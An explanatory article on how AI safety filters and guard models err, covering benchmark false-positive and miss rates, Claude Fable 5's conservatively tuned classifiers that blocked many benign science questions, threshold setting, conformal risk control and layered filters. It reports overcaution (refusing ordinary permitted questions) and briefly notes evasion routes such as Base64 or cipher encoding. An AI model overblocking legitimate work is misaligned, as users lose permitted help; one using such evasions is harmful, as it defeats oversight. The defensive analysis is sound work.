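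### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

*Safety-Flag* compares models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, split roughly equally between violating and acceptable. It covers dedicated guard models and general-purpose language models prompted to act as moderators. Two of the general-purpose models had almost the same accuracy, 86.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. But Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 18.6% of acceptable items and missed 8.7% of violating ones, while GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%.

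In the example with one million outputs and 1,000 violations, these rates would give Qwen2.5-32B about 186,000 false positives and 87 misses, and GPT-5.4 mini about 97,000 false positives and 194 misses. Choosing GPT-5.4 mini would avoid about 89,000 false positives but let through 107 more violations.

Smaller models in the same test erred more heavily in one direction. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of acceptable items, including a sentence from someone who had found coming out to their parents difficult but freeing. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged only 10%, but it missed 54% of violating items, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The models' accuracies, 54% and 68% respectively, show that both were weak moderators but not that they failed in opposite ways.

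Trivial details of the prompt can determine whether a model flags too much or too little. Each model had to answer "A" to flag an item and "B" to pass it. When the letters were swapped on a set of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B's false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. The model evidently tended to answer "B" whatever it stood for. Anyone who uses a prompted general-purpose model as a filter should therefore test the exact prompt they plan to use.

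### Differences between datasets, harm categories and languages

A single model's error rates also vary widely between datasets. The table gives false-positive and miss rates from *Safety-Flag* for three of the general-purpose models.

| Dataset | What it contains | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that look harmful, and harmful counterparts | 34% / 0% | 36% / 0% | 9% / 16% |
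| BeaverTails | Prompts with their responses | 36% / 13% | 22% / 38% | 7% / 94% |
| Aegis | Prompts and conversations | 30% / 6% | 65% / 4% | 41% / 21% |
| ToxiChat | Offensive dialogue | 7% / 13% | 27% / 7% | 2% / 66% |
| ToxiGen | Statements about groups | 33% / 2% | 61% / 0% | 1% / 72% |

Mistral-7B's errors are mostly false flags on ToxiGen and mostly missed violations on BeaverTails. Each rate is based on only about 100 items, so a 30% result has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, but many of these differences are far larger. BeaverTails is the closest of the five to an output filter's task because each item pairs a prompt with its response, and all three models missed at least 13% of violations there.

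Studies of the same guard can report conflicting error rates. In *Safety-Flag*, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% of acceptable items and missed 50.2% of violating ones. Wu and colleagues found far more false positives than misses for the same model. Results for gpt-oss-safeguard also conflict. Its F1 on the prompts in TRACE was 87.0%, which means it missed at most 23% of the unsafe ones, but Harsh and colleagues report a miss rate of 75%. Both models judge text against a policy in their input, so differences in policy wording, as well as in test items, may explain some of the conflict. A published error rate depends on the guard, its policy text, its threshold and the dataset.

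Recall varied similarly across harm categories. Averaged over the 14 models that Harsh and colleagues tested, it was 78% for suicide and self-harm, 71% for violence, 62% for hate speech, 51% for profanity and 43% for threats. Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of violent items and 88% of profane ones, while EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, missed 81% of violent items and 8% of profane ones. These differences partly reflect the sources of the items. All 173 self-harm items came from BeaverTails, while RealToxicityPrompts, which was labeled by Perspective, was the main source of the 17,187 threats. The low recall on threats may therefore be due as much to Perspective's labels as to the difficulty of detecting threatening language.

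In TRACE, 17 of the 18 guards had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts and final answers than on English ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, for example, scored 88.7% on final answers to Chinese prompts and 85.2% on final answers to English ones. Llama Guard 4 was the exception, with 57.4% on Chinese prompts and 69.1% on English ones. Some of the difference may come from a larger share of unsafe items in the Chinese data, since F1 rises with that share.

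Encoding the prompt hurt detection much more than the choice between these two languages did. Some attacks hid the request in a simple cipher or in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On final answers to these prompts, YuFeng-XGuard-8B had an F1 of 35.2%, compared with 86.1% on the whole test, and PolyGuard-8B had an F1 of 29.9%, compared with 84.2%.

### Why benchmark rates do not carry over to live traffic

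Violating items are far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary outputs. According to the counts in *SafeRoute* (2025), 44% of the prompts and 17% of the responses in the WildGuardMix test set are harmful. In ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts to a public chatbot, 7% are harmful, which is still 70 times the prevalence in the million-output example. The best threshold depends on the true share, which operators often don't know in advance, so *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards at the standard threshold of 0.5.

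With YuFeng-XGuard-8B's error rates on final answers, the example would have 894 correct flags and about 147,000 wrong ones, a precision of 0.6%, compared with 83% in TRACE. No company could run a popular chatbot with a filter that wrongly blocked 15% of acceptable answers. Live systems do much better. Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifier, for example, has a refusal rate of 0.05%. The comparison is loose because that system targets a narrower set of harms, but better engineering alone can't explain a 300-fold gap.

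Much of the gap between benchmark and live error rates comes from the choice of test items. Benchmark designers deliberately include difficult cases, because easy ones would not separate good classifiers from bad. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes XSTest as a hand-built set in which 250 of the 450 prompts are safe but contain words often associated with unsafe requests. A question about how to kill a stuck computer process is of this type. Such prompts help reveal what a classifier gets wrong, but they make up only a small share of what people ask.

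Suppose a guard wrongly flags 15% of tricky acceptable answers and 0.02% of ordinary ones. On a benchmark that contains only tricky answers, its false-positive rate is 15%. If one live answer in 200 is tricky, the same guard's live rate is 0.005 × 15% + 0.995 × 0.02%, or just under 0.1%. A specialist service whose users mostly ask tricky questions could still have a rate close to the benchmark's.

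A guard's miss rate can be higher or lower in live use than on a benchmark. A benchmark full of disguised requests may overstate how often the guard misses plain ones. But real attackers can keep rewording a request until it gets through, which a benchmark with fixed attacks doesn't measure.

A guard's training data may also overlap with the test data. Developers train guards on public datasets, and researchers test them on other parts of the same datasets, which have similar wording and the same labeling rules. Alibaba trained Octopus, one of the guards tested in TRACE, on S-Eval, which also supplied the test's unsafe prompts. Octopus still scored lower on prompts than PolyGuard-8B. *Safety-Flag* reports results separately for guards tested on benchmarks that overlap with their training data.

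Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, measured what happens without this advantage. They combined 32,460 items from nine datasets and relabeled them under one set of 15 harm categories. Three language models agreed on labels for 20,133 items, and people decided the other 12,327. The researchers then trained several guards on most of the items from seven datasets and tested them on the remaining items and on the two datasets left out of this training.

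The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.3% on the familiar datasets and 36.9% on the unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 81.5%, because most of the unfamiliar items were safe. A smaller share of unsafe items lowers F1 even when a guard is equally good, but that can't account for the whole drop. The accuracy and F1 figures together imply that Qwen3Guard missed at most 16% of unsafe items in the familiar datasets and at least 64% in the unfamiliar ones. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma scored higher on the unfamiliar datasets, with F1 scores of about 66%. The results on the familiar datasets gave no indication of this difference, because all three guards had F1 scores between 90% and 92% there.

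### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 gave rare public evidence of false positives in a deployed system. Fable 5 shares an underlying system with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 redirected certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers check both requests and outputs, so the figures below don't measure output filtering alone.

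Anthropic announced that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Like the Constitutional Classifier's 0.05%, the 5% figure includes correct flags as well as wrong ones. If 1% of sessions broke the rules, the share of sessions wrongly flagged could be up to 4% if the classifiers caught every violation, or up to 5% if they caught none.

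A rate per session is also not comparable with a rate per query. If sessions averaged 20 queries and each flagged session had one flagged query, a 5% session rate would mean the classifiers flagged 0.25% of queries.

Flag rates varied widely around the average, depending on the topic. Someone planning a holiday would rarely have seen a flag, but on the day after launch, even "What is protein?" triggered a switch for the writer at Understanding AI. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, a company that tests language models, found that the safeguards blocked nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

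### The effect on outside benchmark scores

The blocks made Fable 5 difficult for outsiders to test. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered the flagged prompts, and the switch appeared only in a separate log. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. Testers had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers, and their choice could change the result completely.

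Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8's answers included and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers, placing second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, placing 94th. The difference consists of questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the safeguards blocked at least 37.6% of the set. Testers routinely give these exam-style questions to every new model, so nearly all of those blocks were presumably false positives in the ordinary sense. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

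The safeguards also triggered fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The safeguards did not necessarily cause the whole difference, since the diverted tasks may have been harder.

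The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside project, measured the false-positive rate directly by giving the model harmless academic multiple-choice questions and counting the refusals, with Opus 4.8 as a control. According to the project, the results apply only to the time of testing, because Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

### Why Anthropic accepted wrong blocks

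Fable 5 has a large safety margin because its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, as Anthropic acknowledges, and users can trick them. Anthropic says its tests showed that the model could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable anywhere else, so a miss could be catastrophic. It estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

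Harmful and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A person with bad intentions can describe dangerous work as research of this kind.

Users and Anthropic may disagree about which blocks are errors. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and also high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as testing a client's defenses by breaking in. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, as part of the safety margin. Anthropic describes a block as a likely false positive only when the work is clearly benign, such as debugging or analyzing logs. A security consultant whose authorized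 test is refused would also call that an error, but under Anthropic's policy the classifier worked as intended.

The strongest objections were about secrecy. At launch, Anthropic planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and that critics feared it would undermine academic research and independent testing. Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch and said it would switch such users to Opus 4.8 openly. This made wrong blocks easier to notice and report, but not less common. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives as the company adjusted the classifiers to new threats.

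### The August 2026 biology update

On August 7, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Before retraining it, Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment on the rewritten rules, which described harmless uses in detail.

The 85% figure is again a drop in the number of flags. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them on dangerous requests, and the new one produces 150 on the same traffic. If the new one still catches all 100 dangerous requests, false positives have fallen from 900 to 50, a drop of 94%. If it catches only 60, false positives have fallen to 90 and 40 dangerous requests now get through. Both outcomes are consistent with the announcement, which gives no miss rate.

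The size of the drop shows how broad the original classifier was. If the retrained classifier flagged nothing that the original had not, it lets through about 85% of the requests that used to trigger fallbacks. The remaining fallbacks are not all false positives, since Anthropic still intends to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It has a verification program that gives people who do that work access to other Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards.

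## Choosing a threshold and combining several filters

An operator who cannot retrain a filter can still change how often it errs, either by moving the threshold or by adding another filter.

### How the threshold trades misses for false positives

Suppose a filter gives each of 10,000 outputs one of six scores, and 720 of the outputs are violating. Each row of the table shows how many outputs received a score and what happens if the operator makes that score the threshold. The last column adds up the errors, counting each miss as four false positives.

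| Score | Violating | Acceptable | Misses | False positives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 180 | 20 | 540 | 20 | 2,180 |
| 0.70 | 140 | 60 | 400 | 80 | 1,680 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 180 | 1,380 |
| 0.30 | 120 | 280 | 180 | 460 | 1,180 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 900 | 80 | 1,360 | 1,680 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 7,920 | 0 | 9,280 | 9,280 |

Each step down the table catches more violating outputs, but it adds more false positives per additional violation caught than the step before. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 140 more violations and adds 60 false positives. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 catches another 80 violations and adds 7,920 false positives.

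*CT0* (2026) reports a test of a classifier on 2,000 harmful requests written to slip past safeguards and 210 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised recall from 88.9% to 95.5%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 16.2%.

### Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

If the score is a true probability, the operator can calculate the best threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let *C*_FP be the cost of flagging an acceptable output, *C*_FN the cost of passing a violating one, and *q* the probability that a given output is violating. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of *q* × *C*_FN. Flagging is cheaper when the second number is larger, which rearranges to

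*q* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If a false positive has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. The filter should flag outputs that score 0.3 and pass those that score 0.1, which gives the lowest weighted error total in the table, 1,180. If a miss had 200 times the weight of a false positive, the threshold would fall to about 0.005 and the filter would flag all 10,000 outputs. Anthropic's broad biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 follow the same logic.

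An operator with enough labeled outputs can also compare the total weighted error at each threshold directly, even if the scores aren't probabilities. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for Google DeepMind's cyberattack filters by minimizing a weighted sum of false-positive and miss rates, with the most weight on false positives in traffic unrelated to cybersecurity.

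A sum of rates also has to reflect prevalence, because a false-positive rate applies to far more outputs than a miss rate does. *Safety-Flag* uses this formula, where *p* is prevalence, *f* the false-positive rate, *m* the miss rate and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false positive:

cost per output = (1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × λ × *m*

By this measure, the benchmark's comparison favors OLMo-2-7B when at most 5% of content is violating, even though the model misses 54% of violations. The comparison leaves out the option of no filter. At 1% prevalence, OLMo-2-7B misclassifies 10.2% of outputs, while having no filter lets through the 1% that are violating. At that prevalence, having no filter is better than using either OLMo-2-7B or Qwen2.5-32B until a miss is weighted about 20 times as heavily as a false positive, and beyond that point Qwen2.5-32B is the best of the three.

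### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if the filter is calibrated, so that 30% of the outputs scoring 0.3 really are violating. The usual test is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort a filter's verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

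Suppose a filter gives 300 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 180 are right, and 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.10. The second group makes up a quarter of the verdicts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ¼ × 0.10, or 0.025.

*Safety Reconstructed* compares 13 guard models on seven benchmarks that its researchers had not used to train their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows four of them. (The F1 average leaves out one benchmark that has only harmless prompts.)

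| Guard model | Mean F1 | Mean ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9% | 0.088 | 0.019 to 0.160 |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 0.109 | 0.021 to 0.238 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 82.8% | 0.138 | 0.032 to 0.269 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1% | 0.095 | 0.025 to 0.266 |

Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 guards at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but its probabilities were less reliable than those of Llama Guard 3, a weaker classifier. It also made many more errors with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did. Calibration varied more between benchmarks than between guards, so a buyer can't assume that a guard with a low average calibration error will be well calibrated on their own traffic.

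A filter can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still fail to separate violating outputs from acceptable ones. For example, if 10% of outputs are violating, a filter that scores every output 0.1 is perfectly calibrated. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B had both the lowest ECE and the highest miss rate of the five models in the main ranking.

All six general-purpose models in that benchmark were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides every logit by a single number that the operator fits on labeled examples. It reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B needed the largest divisor, 9, which turns a logit of 4.5 into 0.5 and lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.62.

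Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of outputs or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change verdicts at a threshold chosen with the cost rule. For example, a logit of −4.5 gives a score of 0.01 before scaling and 0.38 after, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would flag that output only after scaling.

Prevalence also matters, as it does for Perspective's scores. A guard calibrated on a benchmark where half the items are violating will give probabilities that are too high for live traffic, where violations are rarer. An operator who applied the 0.2 threshold without correcting these probabilities would flag outputs that should pass under the cost rule.

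### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold from labeled examples without treating scores as probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that it limits the expected value of a chosen error, such as the miss rate. The operator collects *n* violating outputs, called the calibration set, and chooses a maximum miss rate α. If *m*(*t*) of those outputs score below a threshold *t*, the operator picks the highest *t* for which

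(*m*(*t*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 100 outputs and a limit of 5%, *m*(*t*) can be at most 4, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The extra 1 stands for the next violating output, which the formula counts as a miss because its score is still unknown. The filter will miss that output only if its score is among the lowest five of the 101. If every rank is equally likely, the chance of a miss is 5/101, or just under 5%.

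The general method covers any loss that has an upper limit *B* and never increases as the filter becomes stricter. The operator chooses the least strict setting for which *n*/(*n* + 1) × average loss + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so a particular threshold can do worse. In the example, about one calibration set in eleven would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 8%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images with a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits exceeded the limit.

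The calibration set and future outputs must also be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new model, a revised policy or a new kind of attack can break this assumption. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConformalGuard* that a limit of α on the false-positive rate rises to α + ε if two populations of acceptable items differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event). With a 1% limit, a difference of 2% could triple the false-positive rate.

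Bista and colleagues used 2,000 legitimate emails to set conformal thresholds for phishing filters, with a false-positive limit of 1%. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way on separate validation data gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false-positive rate of 4.0%. The conformal threshold reduced it to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. These models returned only 10 or 11 different scores, so the next stricter threshold could be much stricter than necessary. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

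Limiting one type of error also does not limit the other. *Conf-Guard* (2026) acknowledges that its filter for conversations would satisfy its guarantee by stopping every conversation before the first reply. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) tested a warning system with a score that contained no information about danger. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false-positive rate was between 90% and 95%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that the method also blocks everything when the limit is below about 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of violating examples. Avoiding this with a miss-rate limit of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 such examples.

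Operators should also check which total the limit is a percentage of. *CORA* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate phone apps, limits harmful actions to a set share of all actions, for example 1%. In the million-output service described earlier, only 0.1% of outputs are violations, so the service would meet a 1% limit of this kind without a filter. A 1% limit on the miss rate would require the filter to catch at least 99% of violations.

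### Why zero misses on 100 examples proves little

One shortcut is to set the threshold at the lowest score among 100 known violations, so that the filter catches all 100. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this for three toxicity classifiers they had trained, then looked at the scores of 10,000 harmful examples.

| Classifier | Threshold with no misses on 100 examples | Acceptable examples wrongly flagged, of 100 | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful examples |
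|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.13 | 59 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 83 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 3 | 0.003 |

The researchers chose the threshold to catch all 100 examples, so the perfect recall is not evidence of a good filter. A filter that assigned random scores would also catch all 100 if its threshold were set at the lowest score it gave any of them. By the conformal formula, the average chance of missing the next violation is 1/101, or about 1%, but the true rate for a particular threshold could easily be 2% or 3%. Even a 1% rate would mean about 100 misses among 10,000 violations.

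The much lower scores in the last column are unsurprising. If all the examples come from the same population, the lowest of 10,000 scores will be below the lowest of 100 about 99% of the time. The scores show that all three classifiers still miss some harmful text, but not how often. To measure the miss rate at the chosen threshold, the operator needs violating examples that were not used to choose it.

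### Two filters that must both flag

In a cascade, a filter that needs little compute checks every output and sends suspicious ones to a stronger filter. If the system blocks an output only when both filters flag it, the stronger filter can remove the first filter's false positives but can't catch what the first filter missed.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5,000 of 100,000 outputs (5%) are violating. The first filter takes little compute and has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. It sends 4,500 violating outputs and 28,500 acceptable ones to a second, stronger filter, which has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If the two filters' errors are independent, the second filter flags 3,825 of the violating outputs and 2,850 of the acceptable ones. Compared with using the first filter alone, precision rises from 14% to 57%, but the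 number of missed violations increases from 500 to 1,175.

Two filters are independent if, among violating outputs, a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other misses, and the same holds for false positives among acceptable outputs. The cascade's sensitivity is then the product of the two sensitivities, and its false-positive rate is the product of the two false-positive rates.

The lightweight first filter should therefore have a low threshold. Its false positives only add some computation, as Cunningham and colleagues point out about Anthropic's cascade, but later filters don't check what it misses.

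Some cascades also let the less compute-intensive filter block on its own. Kramár and colleagues used a probe with two thresholds. It passed prompts with very low scores, blocked those with very high scores and sent the rest to a language model. The combination used the language model less than 10% of the time and missed fewer attacks than the model did alone. This is possible because the probe can block an attack that the language model would have missed. However, the test used prompts rather than outputs, and the margins of error were wide.

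The middle band, where items are sent to the stronger stage, should surround the blocking threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends on only items scoring between 0.10 and 0.20. A margin of 0.15 sends on everything from 0 to 0.30, and the stronger stage then takes up most of the running time, according to *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025).

Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers works the same way, provided the filter is less confident when it is wrong. In *Safety-Flag*, sending the least confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts to reviewers reduced the error rate on the remaining half from 13.6% to 4.4%. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%.

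### Layers that can each block

Other systems block an output if any of several filters flags it. With independent errors, miss rates multiply, while false positives accumulate. The two filters from the previous example would perform as follows:

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter alone | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Stronger filter alone | 15% | 10% | 31% |
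| Both must flag | 23.5% | 3% | 57% |
| Either may block | 1.5% | 37% | 12% |

The main reason to use several layers is the 1.5% miss rate, which depends heavily on the filters' errors being independent. If the stronger filter missed everything the other filter missed, the combination would miss 10% (15% × 0.667), no better than the other filter alone.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) includes figures that can be used to test whether filters err independently. One layer checks the prompt, another checks the images, and either can block. OpenAI ran the system on prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies and recorded what each layer would have caught.

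| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 | 406 |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | about 20 | about 56 |
| Actually missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 violating images and the prompt layer missed 156. If their errors were independent, the expected number missed by both would be 87 × 156 / 685, or 19.8. Both layers actually missed 27, which suggests that they share some weaknesses, although chance alone would produce at least that many about 4% of the time. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before it generates an image, the number missed by both is almost exactly what we would expect from independent errors. It probably helps that the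 two layers examine different evidence, since a harmless-sounding prompt can produce an obviously violating image.

Thinking mode produced violating images in 6.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% in standard mode, but the filter layers caught a smaller share of them. The share of all images that were violating and uncaught was therefore nearly the same, 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode. A likely explanation is that the model avoided the more obvious violations in thinking mode, so those that remained were harder for the filters to catch.

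The prompts were adversarial, so these figures do not measure miss rates in ordinary use. The reference label was a consensus of ten judgments by an automated grader. If the grader and the image layer miss some of the same unacceptable images, the layer looks more sensitive than it is. The system card gives no false-positive rate for the combined layers, so readers can't tell how many acceptable images they would block.

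### When filters make the same mistakes

Two language models may miss many more of the same cases than OpenAI's layers do. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters on actions that AI agents might take, such as deleting a database. Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, two language models each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Since 0.105 to the power of 1.3 is about 5%, the pair performed roughly as well as 1.3 independent filters.

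One of these models worked much better when combined with fixed rules that searched the action's text for dangerous patterns. The rules missed 13.4% on their own. If the model and the rules erred independently, 1.4% would get past both, and 1.3% did. *Agentic Security* similarly recommends adding a filter from a different provider, a filter that examines a different kind of evidence, or a rule-based check. Giving the same model two different prompts adds little.

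Shared misses lower the combined miss rate when both filters must flag an action. If Yang's two language models were arranged that way, the miss rate would be 19.9% with independent errors but 15.8% with the overlap Yang observed, because the models missed many of the same actions. Shared false positives would be harmful, however, since the second model would also flag actions that the first had wrongly flagged.

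A filter's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to a combination. Yang found that an extra set of rules cut the rule filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when cases referred to a person were counted as misses. But when Yang combined the rule filter with any three of the four language models, the extra rules caught nothing that the combination would otherwise have missed. Yang also warns that the results come from fixed collections of actions. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the language models to catch it.

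## Human judgments as the standard for correctness

Evaluators call a filter's verdict an error when it disagrees with the reference label, even if the label is wrong. Reviewers sometimes misread an output or disagree about what the rule means. When violations are rare, even careful reviewers can report many more misses than the filter made.

### How reviewers make a reference label

An operator usually begins with a written policy that defines a violation, lists exceptions and gives borderline examples. Reviewers practice on outputs that experts have already labeled. At least two reviewers then label each new output independently. If they disagree, the majority decides, or an experienced adjudicator settles the case using the policy.

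Taking a majority vote among reviewers removes many individual mistakes. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), which is about lawyers' searches for relevant documents, argues that a majority vote will probably have higher precision and recall than any single reviewer when both are judged against an independent assessment. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly mark 1% of acceptable outputs as violating. If their errors are independent, the majority will wrongly mark only about 0.03% of those outputs. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the reviewers make.

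Developers now use models for much of this labeling. For *DT-Guard* (2026), a guard trained on publicly available safety datasets, a language model assigned each item an intent, a harm category and a label of safe, unsafe or borderline. The developers compared that label with the dataset's original one and used repeated voting and expert checks to control quality.

Reviewers of safety filters also have to look at disturbing material. Operators can warn them, limit their hours, blur images and let them skip items. Another reviewer should label the skipped items, because dropping them could remove the worst violations from the sample. Hartmann and colleagues published their archive of Perspective scores with record identifiers instead of the texts, which limits the spread of offensive material.

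### Measuring agreement with kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of outputs that two raters label the same way. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two raters label 1,000 outputs:

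| | Rater B: violating | Rater B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: violating | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: acceptable | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 990 of 1,000 outputs, so *p*ₒ is 0.99. Each rater marks 1% of outputs as violating. If they marked outputs at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or 0.49.

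Kappa is low because almost all of the raw agreement is on obviously acceptable outputs. When one rater marks an output as violating, the other agrees only half the time. If half of the 1,000 outputs were violating and the raters still disagreed on ten, five in each direction, kappa would be 0.98. A kappa from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how consistently reviewers will label live traffic.

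The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests that every agreement measure changes with prevalence. In its example, a new test and an older one agree on 95.9% of patients. If there are four times as many healthy patients and both tests perform as before, overall agreement rises to 97.5%, but the share of the older test's positives that are also positive on the new test falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. The FDA recommends reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately. In the table above, agreement is 50% on positives and 99.5% on negatives.

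Cohen's kappa covers two raters who label the same outputs. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing labels:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is how often two labels of the same output differ, and *D*ₑ is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole set would differ. Suppose three raters label four outputs. All three mark one output as violating, two mark another, and nobody marks the other two. Two of the three pairs of raters disagree about the second output and no pair disagrees about the rest, so *D*ₒ is 2/3 divided by 4, or 1/6. Five of the 12 labels are "violating" and seven are "acceptable", so *D*ₑ is 2 × 5 × 7 / (12 × 11), or 35/66. Alpha is therefore 0.69. Alpha can also be adapted to severity scales, where confusing "mild" with "extreme" counts as a bigger disagreement than confusing neighboring levels. Like kappa, it tends to be low when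 violations are rare.

High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right. The two tests in the FDA's example agreed on 211 of the original 220 patients, and both were wrong about seven of them.

### Mistakes and contested cases

Neither kappa nor alpha shows why raters disagree. A reviewer who missed a slur in a long answer will usually change the label once someone points it out. Two reviewers who have both read a joke about men carefully may still disagree about whether it demeans a group. More careful reading prevents errors like the missed slur, but resolving the disagreement over the joke requires a clearer policy or a decision about whose view should count.

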